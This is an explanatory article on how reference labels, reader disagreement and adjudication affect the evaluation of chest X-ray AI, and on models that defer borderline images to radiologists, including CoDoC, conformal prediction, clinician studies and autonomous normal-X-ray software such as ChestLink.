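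Scoring a model against the readers' vote shares helps only partly. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* argues that even with measures of this kind, an expert's score can fall to the level of a coin toss. On an image that 60% of readers would call positive, the expected squared error against a random reader is 0.24 for an output of 0.6 and 0.25 for an output of 0.5, so the best possible output scores barely better than a coin toss. But an output of 0.95 has an expected error of 0.36. Vote shares can therefore identify a model that is overconfident on contested images, which majority labels cannot do, but neither kind of label shows whether the model is right about the patient.

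### Labels from the image or labels from the report

A developer who has chosen a panel must also decide whether its members will label the images or the reports. Fytas and colleagues measured how much this choice changes a model's results, using the 650 Cambridge patients for whom the same two consultant radiologists had labelled X-rays and reports separately. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements over the images. The main analysis covers the four findings with at least 50 positive labels in one of the two sources, which excludes pneumonia.

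The two radiologists agreed well about what the reports said, with kappas of 0.80 to 0.94. They agreed much less about the images, with kappas of 0.67 for pleural effusion, 0.42 for lung opacity and 0.15 for atelectasis.

Consolidation is the clearest example of report labels and image labels recording different things. The radiologists agreed almost perfectly on which reports mentioned it (0.94), yet kappa between the report labels and the settled image labels was only about 0.22. Careless reading of the reports cannot explain that gap, and Fytas and colleagues attribute it largely to the clinical history that the image readers lacked. For pleural effusion, which is easier to recognise without a history, kappa was about 0.55. Across 12 findings, the report labels were negative for 469 of 794 positive image labels (59%), and the image labels were negative for 245 of 618 positive report labels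 (40%).

Fytas and colleagues then scored the same models against each set of labels. Some were conventional image classifiers, and others were vision-language models, which learn by matching X-rays with the text of their reports. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) many of them on about 13,000 other X-rays from the same hospitals, using labels that software had extracted from reports.

Although the training labels came from reports, the models agreed better with the image labels than with the report labels. Their average AUC for consolidation was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.71 against the report labels. For lung opacity, it was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.73 to 0.74 against the report labels. This is plausible if reports draw on facts about the patient that the X-ray doesn't show, since no image classifier can learn those.

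The ranking of the models also changed. Fytas and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose that switching labels moves the top two of five models to third and fourth place, the third and fourth to first and second, and leaves the fifth where it was. The sum of *d*² is then 16 and ρ is 0.2.

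Across all the models, rankings by image labels and by report labels had a correlation of about 0.96 for pleural effusion, 0.88 for consolidation and 0.80 to 0.87 for atelectasis. These correlations are high partly because some models were far worse than others under any labels. Among the fine-tuned vision-language models, which included several of the best, the correlation for atelectasis was 0.21 ± 0.22, so the two rankings were nearly unrelated.

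These changes affected which model a developer would have chosen:

| Finding | Best model by image labels | Its rank by report labels |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | MRM | 4th |
| Consolidation | A different model from the one ranked first by reports | 13th |
| Lung opacity | MRM | 1st |

A version of GLoRIA ranked first for atelectasis under the report labels but ninth under the image labels. On the average of the four findings, MRM ranked first under both sets of labels, so a developer who wanted a single general-purpose model would have chosen it either way.

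Some of the reshuffling is probably due to chance. Fytas and colleagues note that the fine-tuned vision-language models had similar AUCs, and small random differences can easily reorder nearly tied models. The two radiologists' report labels gave very similar rankings, but this does not rule out chance, because the labels were nearly identical and came from the same patients. Comparing rankings from two separate groups of patients, using the same kind of label, would be a better check.

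The researchers repeated the work on 735 X-rays from the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR. Again the choice of label changed the rankings more for atelectasis and consolidation than for pleural effusion. In the Boston reports, kappa between labels from the description of findings and labels from the closing summary averaged only 0.31 over the four findings, and the models' rankings differed depending on which section supplied the labels. "Report-derived" therefore describes a reference label fully only if the developer also names the section.

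Fytas and colleagues advise developers to justify their choice of label source for each finding and intended use. They also warn that a classifier that appears to beat radiologists may only have matched a particular labelling convention more closely, which fits the CheXNet result well. Their study has no CT scans or final diagnoses, so it cannot show which ranking puts the most accurate model first.

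### What the fusion rules reveal about the adjudicator

The Cambridge images had two readings each, so Fytas and colleagues could test whether a simple rule would have given the same labels as the senior radiologist. They compared several rules using weighted kappa:

| Rule for combining two readings | Atelectasis | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only if both readers say so | 0.21 | 0.57 |
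| Dawid-Skene | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Positive if either reader says so | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |
| MACE, which also estimates each reader's reliability | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |

The researchers also tried majority voting, with every tie labelled "uncertain". Its kappas were 0.76 to 0.87, but weighted kappa penalises an "uncertain" label only lightly. When they counted each "uncertain" as a disagreement, kappa for atelectasis fell to 0.14.

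The rules differ mainly on images where only one reader reported a finding, so the success of "positive if either reader says so" confirms that the senior radiologist accepted the positive reading in most disagreements over atelectasis and consolidation.

Fytas and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the final labels from the two readers' labels for all the findings, without the X-rays. Its kappa for atelectasis was 1.00. A network can reach a perfect score by memorising if it is tested on images it trained on, but the simple rule reached 0.90 with no training. So for atelectasis, the final label contained almost no information beyond the two original readings.

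One explanation is that the senior radiologist examined each disputed image and found that the reader who reported atelectasis was nearly always right. That often happens with fractures, but atelectasis is less clear-cut, and the reports were not positive for most of the images given that label. It seems more likely that the senior radiologist had a low threshold for reporting atelectasis, or gave the benefit of the doubt to whichever reader had reported it.

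Labeling an image positive when only one reader marks it makes a finding appear more common. If two readers each call 10 of 100 images positive and agree on 5 of them, including the images that only one reader marked gives 15 positives, and excluding them gives 5. Including them may also explain part of the mismatch between the image and report labels for atelectasis, because the reference will then contain many positives that a single reporting radiologist would leave out.

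*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* argues that an adjudicator's label should count as one more expert's opinion, since a different adjudicator might decide differently. In the Cambridge data, for example, an adjudicator who rejected every positive label given by only one reader would have produced atelectasis labels with a kappa of only 0.21 against the actual ones, about as low as the agreement between image and report labels for consolidation. Fytas and colleagues had no adjudicator for the Boston images, so they labelled them with the "either reader" rule, which made the Cambridge radiologist's apparent leniency part of the reference for a second hospital.

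## Abstention experiments: models that pass borderline images to a reader

When radiologists disagree about whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, a model that must output yes or no can do little better than chance at matching any panel's label. Developers can instead let the model abstain and pass the image to a radiologist. This helps only if the radiologist is more likely to be right than the model, and researchers have to decide what "right" means for an image with no agreed answer.

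### When to abstain

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*, which covers the radiologist's time and the delay. If the probability of pneumonia is *p*, answering "yes" has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and answering "no" has an expected cost of *p*. The better answer costs the smaller of the two, which is the probability of the less likely answer. The model should therefore abstain when

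min(*p*, 1 − *p*) > *c*

If *c* is 0.2, the model abstains whenever *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. When *p* is 0.9, it outputs "yes", with an expected penalty of 0.1. When *p* is 0.7, the best answer has an expected penalty of 0.3, so the model abstains because the penalty for that is lower. If *c* is 0.5 or more, the model never abstains.

The abstention range shifts when one mistake is worse than the other. If the penalty is 5 for missing a pneumonia and still 1 for a false alarm, answering "no" has an expected penalty of 5*p*. With a penalty *c* of 0.2 for abstaining, the model abstains when *p* is between 0.04 and 0.8, so it can rule out pneumonia without a reader only on very clearly negative images.

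The rule needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model's odds are all 2.7 times too high. When it outputs 0.8, the true probability is about 0.6, so it predicts "yes" at an expected loss of 0.4, twice the loss from abstaining. The error doesn't change the model's AUC, because the images stay in the same order. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* tested errors of this size, in both directions, on simulated decisions. In one set of simulations, using the miscalibrated scores led to a recommendation to consult a person in about half of the cases where doing so had no value.

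Even a perfectly calibrated model can give the wrong advice if its probability refers to the wrong thing. Suppose 70% of radiologists would call pneumonia on an image, but they have a low threshold and only 15% of patients with such an image have the disease. With *c* at 0.2, three calibrated models would do three different things:

| What the model predicts | Output | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen reader's answer | 0.70 | Abstain |
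| The majority vote of five readers | 0.84 | Answer "yes" |
| Whether the patient has pneumonia | 0.15 | Answer "no" |

### Unfamiliar images and ambiguous images

With a fixed *c*, every abstention counts as equally useful, but a radiologist can also be wrong. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, trace abstention to work by Chow in 1970 and describe a more general rule called learning to defer. For each image, the system picks the person or model with the lowest expected loss, including any fee.

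A model may be unsure because an image is unlike its training data, for example because the patient has an unusual implant or the hospital uses a different type of machine. A radiologist who has seen many such images can often read them easily. A model may also be unsure because the image is ambiguous to everyone, for example when a faint haze could be caused by infection or a shallow breath. A second reader may then be no better than the first, and *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* argues that an expert may score no better than someone answering at random. More readings of the same X-ray won't settle what the haze is, but a CT scan, a blood test or an earlier X-ray might.

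Montreuil and colleagues extend learning to defer to this problem by letting the system choose who answers and what extra information that person receives. Each cost in the table is the chance of being wrong about the patient plus any fees. The numbers are invented, and the fees are 0.05 for a radiologist and 0.10 for a CT scan.

| Image | Model answers | Radiologist reads the X-ray | Radiologist also has a CT |
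|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar to the model | 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.05 = **0.15** | 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 |
| Ambiguous to everyone | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.10 + 0.15 = **0.25** |

The model's probability is the same in both rows, so a rule based on it alone would treat the two images alike. To tell them apart, the system also needs an estimate of how well a radiologist would do on each.

Montreuil and colleagues tested their method on fact-checking and one other task, not on medical images. Their method allows for training records that lack some of the extra information, but they assume that the reasons for obtaining it are unrelated to the outcome once the input is known. Hospital CT scans would probably break this assumption, because doctors order them partly for symptoms that the X-ray doesn't show.

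### CoDoC: deferral scored against a laboratory test

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, an early system for deferring medical images to clinicians that works with existing commercial software. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version of the preprint in 2023. For each image, CoDoC uses only the software's score. It estimates from past cases with known outcomes how often the software and the clinician are each right at every score, and it defers to the clinician in the ranges where the clinician does better. Because past cases with the disease can be scarce, it smooths these estimates.

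The chest X-ray test of CoDoC used data from 23,954 people at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, half for training and half for testing. Radiologists and five commercial systems had read every X-ray, and each person screened had also had an Xpert laboratory test for tuberculosis, which supplied the reference label. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

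| System | Sensitivity, software alone | Sensitivity, with CoDoC | Specificity, software alone | Specificity, with CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 65.6% | 68.3% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.5% | 64.2% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 89.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 90.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 92.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 71.7% |

With the first three systems, specificity rose significantly and sensitivity barely changed, but a radiologist had to do one reading for every three or four patients. The researchers found no real improvement with systems 4 and 5, the two most accurate. Specificity rose, but sensitivity fell by about a point, and a developer could also make that trade by raising the software's threshold.

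To check whether a better deferral rule would have helped those two systems, Dvijotham and colleagues deliberately gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by fitting it to the test cases and allowing up to ten separate score ranges for deferral. Even then it did hardly better than the software alone, so no rule based only on the score could have added much. A rule that also used the image might have done better.

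This is the cleanest of the deferral experiments because it scored radiologists against a laboratory test, not against other radiologists' readings. Pneumonia has no equivalent test, but a similar, smaller experiment could use the Geneva and PACSCAN patients, whose diagnoses came from expert panels with CT scans.

### Choosing between the model, a reader and a reader with AI help

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option to accepting the AI's answer or sending the image to a radiologist. A small program, the router, can also send the radiologist the image along with the AI's output. Sun, Strong and Noble tested the system on Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that up to 10 radiologists had read with and without AI help.

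Different radiologists had read different images, so Sun and colleagues pooled their answers and treated them as one reader's. They repeated the experiment on CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, which had no recorded readings with AI help, so they simulated both the AI and the AI-assisted reader by randomly flipping some of the reference labels, at a different rate for each finding. The table shows accuracy, with the best router of each kind in the last two columns.

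| Dataset | AI alone | Readers alone | Readers with AI help | Router with two options | Router with three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.1% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

On Collab-CXR, the three-option router deferred 38.2% of cases and cut the error rate from 7.7% to 2.5%. The router with two options, AI or unassisted reader, did no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect it overfitted the small dataset.

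However, the improvement isn't evidence that the router recognised borderline X-rays. A router that received only the name of the finding, without the image or the AI's output, also reached 97.5%. Such a router has to make the same choice for every patient for a given finding, so if it chose radiologists for pneumonia, it would send them every pneumonia question, however clear the X-ray. Adding a general description of the image to the router's inputs lowered accuracy to 94.4%. The experiment therefore supports dividing the work by finding but provides little evidence about dividing it by image.

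The pooled reader may also make deferral look better than it would be in practice. Averaging several radiologists' answers tends to cancel their individual errors, but a hospital would normally send a deferred image to one person.

### Whose answer counts as correct after deferral

Sun and colleagues mention "ground truth annotations" for Collab-CXR but don't explain who made them or whether any of those people were also in the pool of readers. This matters most on borderline images. Suppose 60% of radiologists would call an image positive and the reference label is the majority vote of five. The chance of matching the reference depends on who answers:

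| Who answers | Chance of matching the reference |
|---|---|
| A model that says "yes" | 68% |
| A radiologist outside the panel | 54% |
| One of the five panel members | 70% |

Deferring to an outside radiologist lowers the score by 14 points, while deferring to a panel member appears to raise it by two. The panel member is no more skilled than the outsider, and the apparent gain arises only because the panel member's own vote helped set the reference.

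Simulated readers exaggerate the benefit further. A simulated reader who reverses 10% of the reference labels matches the reference 90% of the time on every image, even those where real radiologists would split 3–2. Deferral then appears to settle images that no real reader could settle. The CheXpert and VinDr-CXR results in the table of router accuracies depend on simulated readers of this kind, so the Collab-CXR result is better evidence despite its small size.

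### When a reader's answer changes the decision

A radiologist may know something the model doesn't without changing the decision. Suppose a model gives a 0.7 probability of consolidation, the radiologist says "no", and the combined estimate falls to 0.4. If missed cases and false alarms are equally harmful, the threshold for acting is ½, and the radiologist's answer changes the decision from "yes" to "no". If a missed case is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is ⅙, and the decision is "yes" with or without the radiologist. If a false alarm is five times as harmful as a missed case, the threshold is ⅚, and the decision is "no" either way.

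*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* measured how often this happens, using the five CheXpert voters, 500 X-rays and five findings that included consolidation but not pneumonia. The researchers paired each reader with an existing neural network and trained a simple formula to combine the network's output with the reader's answer. The reference was the majority vote of the other four readers, so that no reader got credit for their own vote.

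Among the 10% of images on which each reader contradicted the network most strongly, consulting the reader had no estimated value for 11% at a threshold of ½, 28% at ⅙, and 97% at ⅚. The network's output was rarely as high as ⅚, so its answer at that threshold was nearly always "no", and a single reader could seldom push the estimate past it.

The researchers then gave the reader a limited number of images and compared ways of choosing them. One method estimated the likely value of the reader's answer before the reader saw the image. Another picked the images whose outputs were closest to the threshold, much as the basic abstention rule does. The table shows the average gain per image when the reader saw 20% of them. A correct "yes" or "no" normally earns 1 point, and the more serious mistake loses 5.

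| How the images were chosen | Threshold ½ | Threshold ⅙ | Threshold ⅚ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated value of the reader's answer | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.003 |
| Closest to the threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.003 |
| At random | 0.076 | 0.109 | 0.001 |

Choosing the images closest to the threshold achieved most of the gain and needed no data on the readers. Weighting the two kinds of mistake correctly mattered more. When the researchers chose images as if missed cases and false alarms were equally serious, but scored the decisions with missed cases counting five times as much, the average score at a 20% budget fell from 0.96 to 0.89. The images chosen with equal weights did not overlap with those chosen with the five-to-one weights. A hospital that worries about missed pneumonia should therefore send different X-rays to a reader than one that worries about unnecessary antibiotics, even if both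 use the same model.

The network was weak, which makes the readers look more useful. With a threshold of ½, the gain equals the rise in accuracy. Reviewing the best-chosen half of the images raised accuracy by 33 percentage points, so the network alone can't have been right on more than about 67% of them. The researchers had calibrated it by dividing all its log-odds by a single number. This makes outputs more or less extreme but never moves one across 0.5, so it can't correct a network that gives too many positive predictions.

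The reference understates the readers' accuracy on images where three of the five voters say "yes" and two say "no", because it counts all five as wrong. Including each reader's own vote in the reference would overstate their accuracy instead. Either way, a gain means that the combined answer better predicted what other radiologists would say. The study can't show whether patients would have received better diagnoses.

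### Predicting disagreement from the image

A system that predicts how readers will respond to an image could separate unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. Sharma and colleagues trained their CheXthought model to predict how often radiologists will disagree with one another about a finding and how often AI models will disagree with radiologists. They suggest sending an image to a more experienced reader when the predicted disagreement among radiologists is high. When the predicted disagreement between AI and radiologists is high, the AI's answer shouldn't be the main basis for a decision.

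The model's average predictions were close to the observed rates, both for disagreement among radiologists and for disagreement between AI and radiologists (35.1% against 32.3%). For abstention, though, the ordering matters more than the average, and across findings the ordering was poor:

| Finding | Observed disagreement among radiologists | Predicted disagreement among radiologists |
|---|---|---|
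| Pneumothorax | 37.6% | 35.2% |
| Edema | 35.1% | 36.9% |
| Consolidation | 32.7% | 34.7% |
| Pneumonia | 32.6% | 26.6% |
| Lung opacity | 32.5% | 38.7% |
| Atelectasis | 30.8% | 38.2% |
| Pleural effusion | 29.8% | 38.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 29.1% | 36.7% |
| No finding | 26.4% | 39.2% |

The rank correlation between predicted and observed disagreement is −0.6. The model predicted the most disagreement for "no finding", where radiologists disagreed least, and the least for pneumonia. A hospital that requested a second reading whenever predicted disagreement exceeded 35% would probably request too few for pneumonia and too many for normal X-rays. The observed rates are close together and come from only 300 images, so chance may explain some of the mismatch.

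The AI figures come from three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5, tested on 604 X-rays from the NIH and MIMIC-CXR collections. For pneumonia, AI and human answers differed on 20.0% of images, while the predicted rate was 23.3%. The labels in these collections come from reports, so the human answer was probably taken from a single report, not from several readers' votes. A developer would need to retrain the predictor for newer AI models because they make different mistakes.

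A cheaper approach would be to run several AI models and defer to a reader whenever they disagree, but the same data suggest that this can fail. For "no finding", the AI models disagreed with each other on 24.4% of images and with the human label on 44.1%. They often agreed on an answer that contradicted the human label, and a rule based on their disagreement would not have deferred those images.

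### Prediction sets when the reference label is uncertain

A model can also express doubt by returning every answer that it can't rule out. For a yes-or-no question about pneumonia, it would return "yes", "no" or both, and "both" is an abstention. Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets so that they contain the correct label with a chosen frequency, say 90%. It takes images with known labels that the model hasn't trained on and works in three steps:

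1. Record the probability that the model gave to the correct label of each image.
2. Find the cut-off that about 90% of those probabilities reach or exceed.
3. For a new image, return every answer whose probability is at or above the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.3, an image with an output of 0.8 gets only "yes", because "no" has a probability of 0.2. An image with an output of 0.6 gets both answers.

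The 90% is measured against whatever labels the developer used in step 1. Suppose that for every image in a collection, 60% of radiologists would say "yes", and the labels are majority votes of a very large panel. Every label is then "yes", so a model that always returns only "yes" includes the reference label 100% of the time but leaves out the answer that 40% of radiologists would give.

In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) tested sets of possible diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions, with 1,949 test cases and 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists had ranked the diagnoses they thought plausible, and the researchers converted the rankings into weights for each condition. The researchers aimed for sets that included the right answer 73% of the time. When they set the cut-off using only the top-weighted condition for each case,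 the sets covered 62% of the dermatologists' total weight.

The remedy replaces the single label with several random draws from the experts' answers. If three of five readers said "yes" to an X-ray, about six of every ten draws would be "yes" and the rest "no". The "no" draws lower the cut-off, so more images receive both answers. With ten draws per case, coverage rose to the 73% target, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. On a yes-or-no question, larger sets would mean more abstentions.

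The guaranteed coverage is lower than the coverage seen in practice. Several labels drawn for the same image are not independent cases, so the standard method does not apply, as *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. If the target is to miss at most 27% of the time, the proof for several draws allows up to 54%, which guarantees only 46% coverage. Drawing one label per image restores the full guarantee but makes the result depend more on chance. Stutz and colleagues also offer a version that nearly restores the full guarantee by setting aside some of the labelled images for a correction.

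The coverage guarantee is also an average over all images, which limits its use for borderline ones. Suppose radiologists agree on 90% of X-rays and split evenly on the other 10%. A model that always returns one label, matching the radiologists wherever they agree, covers 90% + 5% = 95% of their answers, so it meets a 90% target without abstaining on any of the disputed X-rays. To prevent this, a developer would have to check coverage separately on images with divided votes, which requires several readings per image.

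The method assumes that new images resemble those used to set the cut-off. Stutz and colleagues note that this assumption fails when the patients or equipment change, so the prediction sets offer no guarantee on the unfamiliar images for which a radiologist's help would be most valuable.

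## Clinician studies and deployed systems: what happens to borderline X-rays in practice

Most of the deferral experiments assumed that doctors who receive an image from an abstaining model read it the same way they would without the model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2026) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine American states, about three-quarters of them physicians. "Selective prediction" is their term for abstention.

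### Clinicians and a model that defers

Each clinician read nine of 45 descriptions of real patients admitted to one hospital with acute respiratory failure, a severe difficulty in breathing. Each description included the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing to the respiratory failure, since a patient could have any combination of them. The clinician then decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

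The clinicians reviewed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a model scored each condition from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning "likely". The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores. Before continuing, this group had to confirm that a deferral meant the model might or might not suspect the condition, and that they should judge for themselves.

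Jabbour and colleagues, rather than the model, decided when to defer. They compared the model's 135 predictions (three per case) with the reference diagnoses and withheld 28, nearly all of them wrong. Half of the 28 concerned pneumonia. The study therefore tests an almost ideal deferral rule. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

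The table covers only the conditions for which the researchers had marked the prediction for withholding.

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient didn't have | Left a condition untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's score, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong scores made clinicians significantly less accurate. Withholding them returned unnecessary treatment to its level without AI, but clinicians missed as many conditions as when they saw the wrong scores. With the scores withheld, accuracy was seven points lower than without AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed conditions was.

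The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue may explain part of that rise, especially since the rise was about the same in both groups. A simple reluctance to treat doesn't fit the figures well, because it should have reduced unnecessary treatment as missed conditions rose. But the uncertainty ranges are wide (19% to 68% for unnecessary treatment with deferral).

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons why clinicians might read a deferral as an all-clear. Despite the confirmation step, some may have taken it to mean the model had found nothing. Others may have given more weight to the conditions that still had scores. If the screen shows 85 for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, the clinician may accept heart failure as the explanation for the breathlessness and stop looking. But clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, so the message probably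 didn't simply reassure them.

Missed conditions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore reduce the increase, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance.

The reference diagnoses came from at least four physicians per patient, who reviewed the medical record and rated each condition from 1 (likely) to 4 (unlikely). The researchers averaged the ratings and split the averages at 2.5. If five physicians gave ratings of 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4, the average would be 2.8, so the label would be "no pneumonia" even though three of them leaned towards pneumonia. Clinicians without AI matched the reference on only 62% of the withheld conditions, so the reviewing physicians probably disagreed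 on many of these too.

### When a blank screen has two meanings

The clinicians in this study at least received a message. If software shows only its positive findings, an abstention looks the same as a negative result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the software sorts their X-rays as follows:

| Software's result | Patients | With pneumonia | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds an opacity | 100 | 70 | Marked |
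| Abstains | 100 | 25 | Blank |
| Finds nothing | 800 | 5 | Blank |

Over time, a doctor would learn that about 3% of patients with a blank screen have pneumonia (30 of 900). The rate is 25% among those on whom the software abstained.

Some evidence suggests that readers relax when software finds nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI shortened reading time by an average of 1.5 seconds, and only on images where it had found nothing. This saved 11 radiologists about 7.8 hours in total over four months. The review concludes that a negative AI result alone cannot exclude an important finding.

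### Software that signs off normal X-rays

Some products now report a chest X-ray without a radiologist if they classify it as normal with high confidence, and leave every other image to a radiologist. The best known is ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, which the medical imaging company Sectra bought in April 2026. According to Sectra's *Oxipit*, ChestLink was the first product for autonomous chest X-ray analysis to gain European Class IIb certification, in 2022. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* explains that the X-rays ChestLink does not sign off go to radiologists with labels and overlays for up to 75 findings. A borderline opacity should therefore reach a radiologist if the software detects it.

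Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), ran ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. For the reference labels, two chest radiologists read each X-ray and a third joined when they disagreed, all without seeing ChestLink's output. They called 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, including 617 with a critical finding.

| | ChestLink | Routine radiology reports |
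|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays recognised as abnormal | 99.1% | 72.3% |
| Critical X-rays recognised as abnormal | 99.8% | 93.5% |
| Normal X-rays recognised as normal | 28.0% | 91.8% |

ChestLink's higher sensitivity does not show that it reads X-rays better than radiologists do. The researchers warned against that comparison because ChestLink is designed only to avoid misses and raises many false alarms as a result (*Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, Diagnostic Imaging). The hospitals also don't routinely report trivial findings, which made up 190 of the 299 abnormalities missing from the reports.

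ChestLink would have signed off 130 X-rays. The panel agreed that 120 were normal, or 7.8% of all X-rays in the study. Nine of the others had trivial findings such as an extra rib, and one showed pneumonia. The 99.8% sensitivity is high partly because it counts hundreds of critical X-rays that the software was never close to signing off. For patients whose X-rays no radiologist would read, the relevant figure is one critical miss in 130. With so few X-rays, the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

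The patient with the missed pneumonia was a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023) describes the opacities as very subtle. The radiologist who wrote the routine report had also called the X-ray normal, but a CT scan five hours later showed the infection. In this case, sending the image to a single radiologist would not have helped.

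RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) covers a second study by the same group, with 1,961 patients. This time the radiologists sorted X-rays into "remarkable" (1,231) and "unremarkable" (730), so that minor findings no longer counted as abnormal. The researchers then tried several thresholds for a commercial AI tool. The percentages, which AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* gives, imply these counts:

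| Sensitivity for remarkable X-rays | Unremarkable X-rays signed off | Remarkable X-rays signed off by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | 25 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% spares radiologists from reading 165 more unremarkable X-rays but adds 11 misses, or 15 X-rays spared for each additional miss. Lowering it further to 98.0% spares only about three for each additional miss.

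Misses also differ in severity. The researchers set the tool to the same sensitivity as the routine reports, 87.2%, and a chest radiologist graded the misses without knowing whether they came from the AI or the reports. ConsultantLive, a medical news site, reports critical miss rates of 2.2% for the AI and 1.1% for the radiologists. Plesner's explanation is that radiologists interpret findings in light of the patient's condition, which the AI does not do. Software that signs off X-rays therefore has to be more sensitive than radiologists to be as safe. At the three thresholds in the table, the AI had fewer critical misses than the reports.

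### What became of the disputed images

In both Danish studies, every X-ray received a single final label, including those that the first two radiologists disagreed about. Those images count the same as the clear ones in the published sensitivities.

A Dutch study shows how much the disputed images can matter. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, an abnormality-detection product, on 1,670 X-rays from two hospitals. Three chest radiologists independently placed each X-ray in one of five categories, from normal (1) to critical (5). They had the original report but no earlier images or CT scans. The researchers used the majority category, or the mean when all three radiologists disagreed.

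Consolidation counted as urgent (4). If one radiologist sees consolidation, another sees only a mild airway change (2) and the third sees nothing (1), the mean is 2.33, which is closest to "clinically irrelevant". If the software then signs off the X-ray, this counts as at most a trivial error in the study, even though one of the three specialists suspected pneumonia.

At a cautious threshold, the software classified 314 X-rays as normal, 19% of the total. According to the reference, 254 of these were normal, 45 had irrelevant findings, 11 had relevant findings and four were urgent. The three radiologists had all agreed on the urgent rating for only one of the four, a mass at the root of the lung that CT confirmed. The other three were rated urgent by 2–1 votes: a small infiltrate beside the heart that CT had not confirmed, possible scarring from tuberculosis, and a nodule that looked like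 a harmless lymph node on CT. At least one of these three was therefore probably not an error by the software. At the manufacturer's default threshold, the software classified 753 X-rays as normal, of which 28 were urgent.

Researchers also disagree about what "normal" means. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, call for a professional or regulatory definition and want manufacturers to publish the criteria they used. Some evaluations use routine reports instead of a panel. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British comparison of ChestLink with 82,761 such reports, classified by language software. According to Oxipit, installation also begins with a trial run on the hospital's own past X-rays and reports. If the report is the reference, the Danish patient's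 missed pneumonia would count as a correct "normal".

### Regulators, reference labels and what the user sees

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most such software through the 510(k) process, in which a company compares its product with one already on sale. According to Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA records, ChestView US draws a box around a suspicious region and labels it as one of four findings, including consolidation. It is intended to assist radiologists and emergency physicians, not replace them. Innolitics also reports that the instructions for another product, qXR-Detect, forbid users to treat its output as the primary interpretation.

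Innolitics' *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System*, the clearance record for a third product, covers software that moves suspected cases of pneumothorax up the radiologist's list. The manufacturer tested the software on 800 X-rays labelled by majority vote of three board-certified radiologists and reported 97% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Three readers answering a yes-or-no question cannot tie, so every image gets a label even when one reader disagrees.

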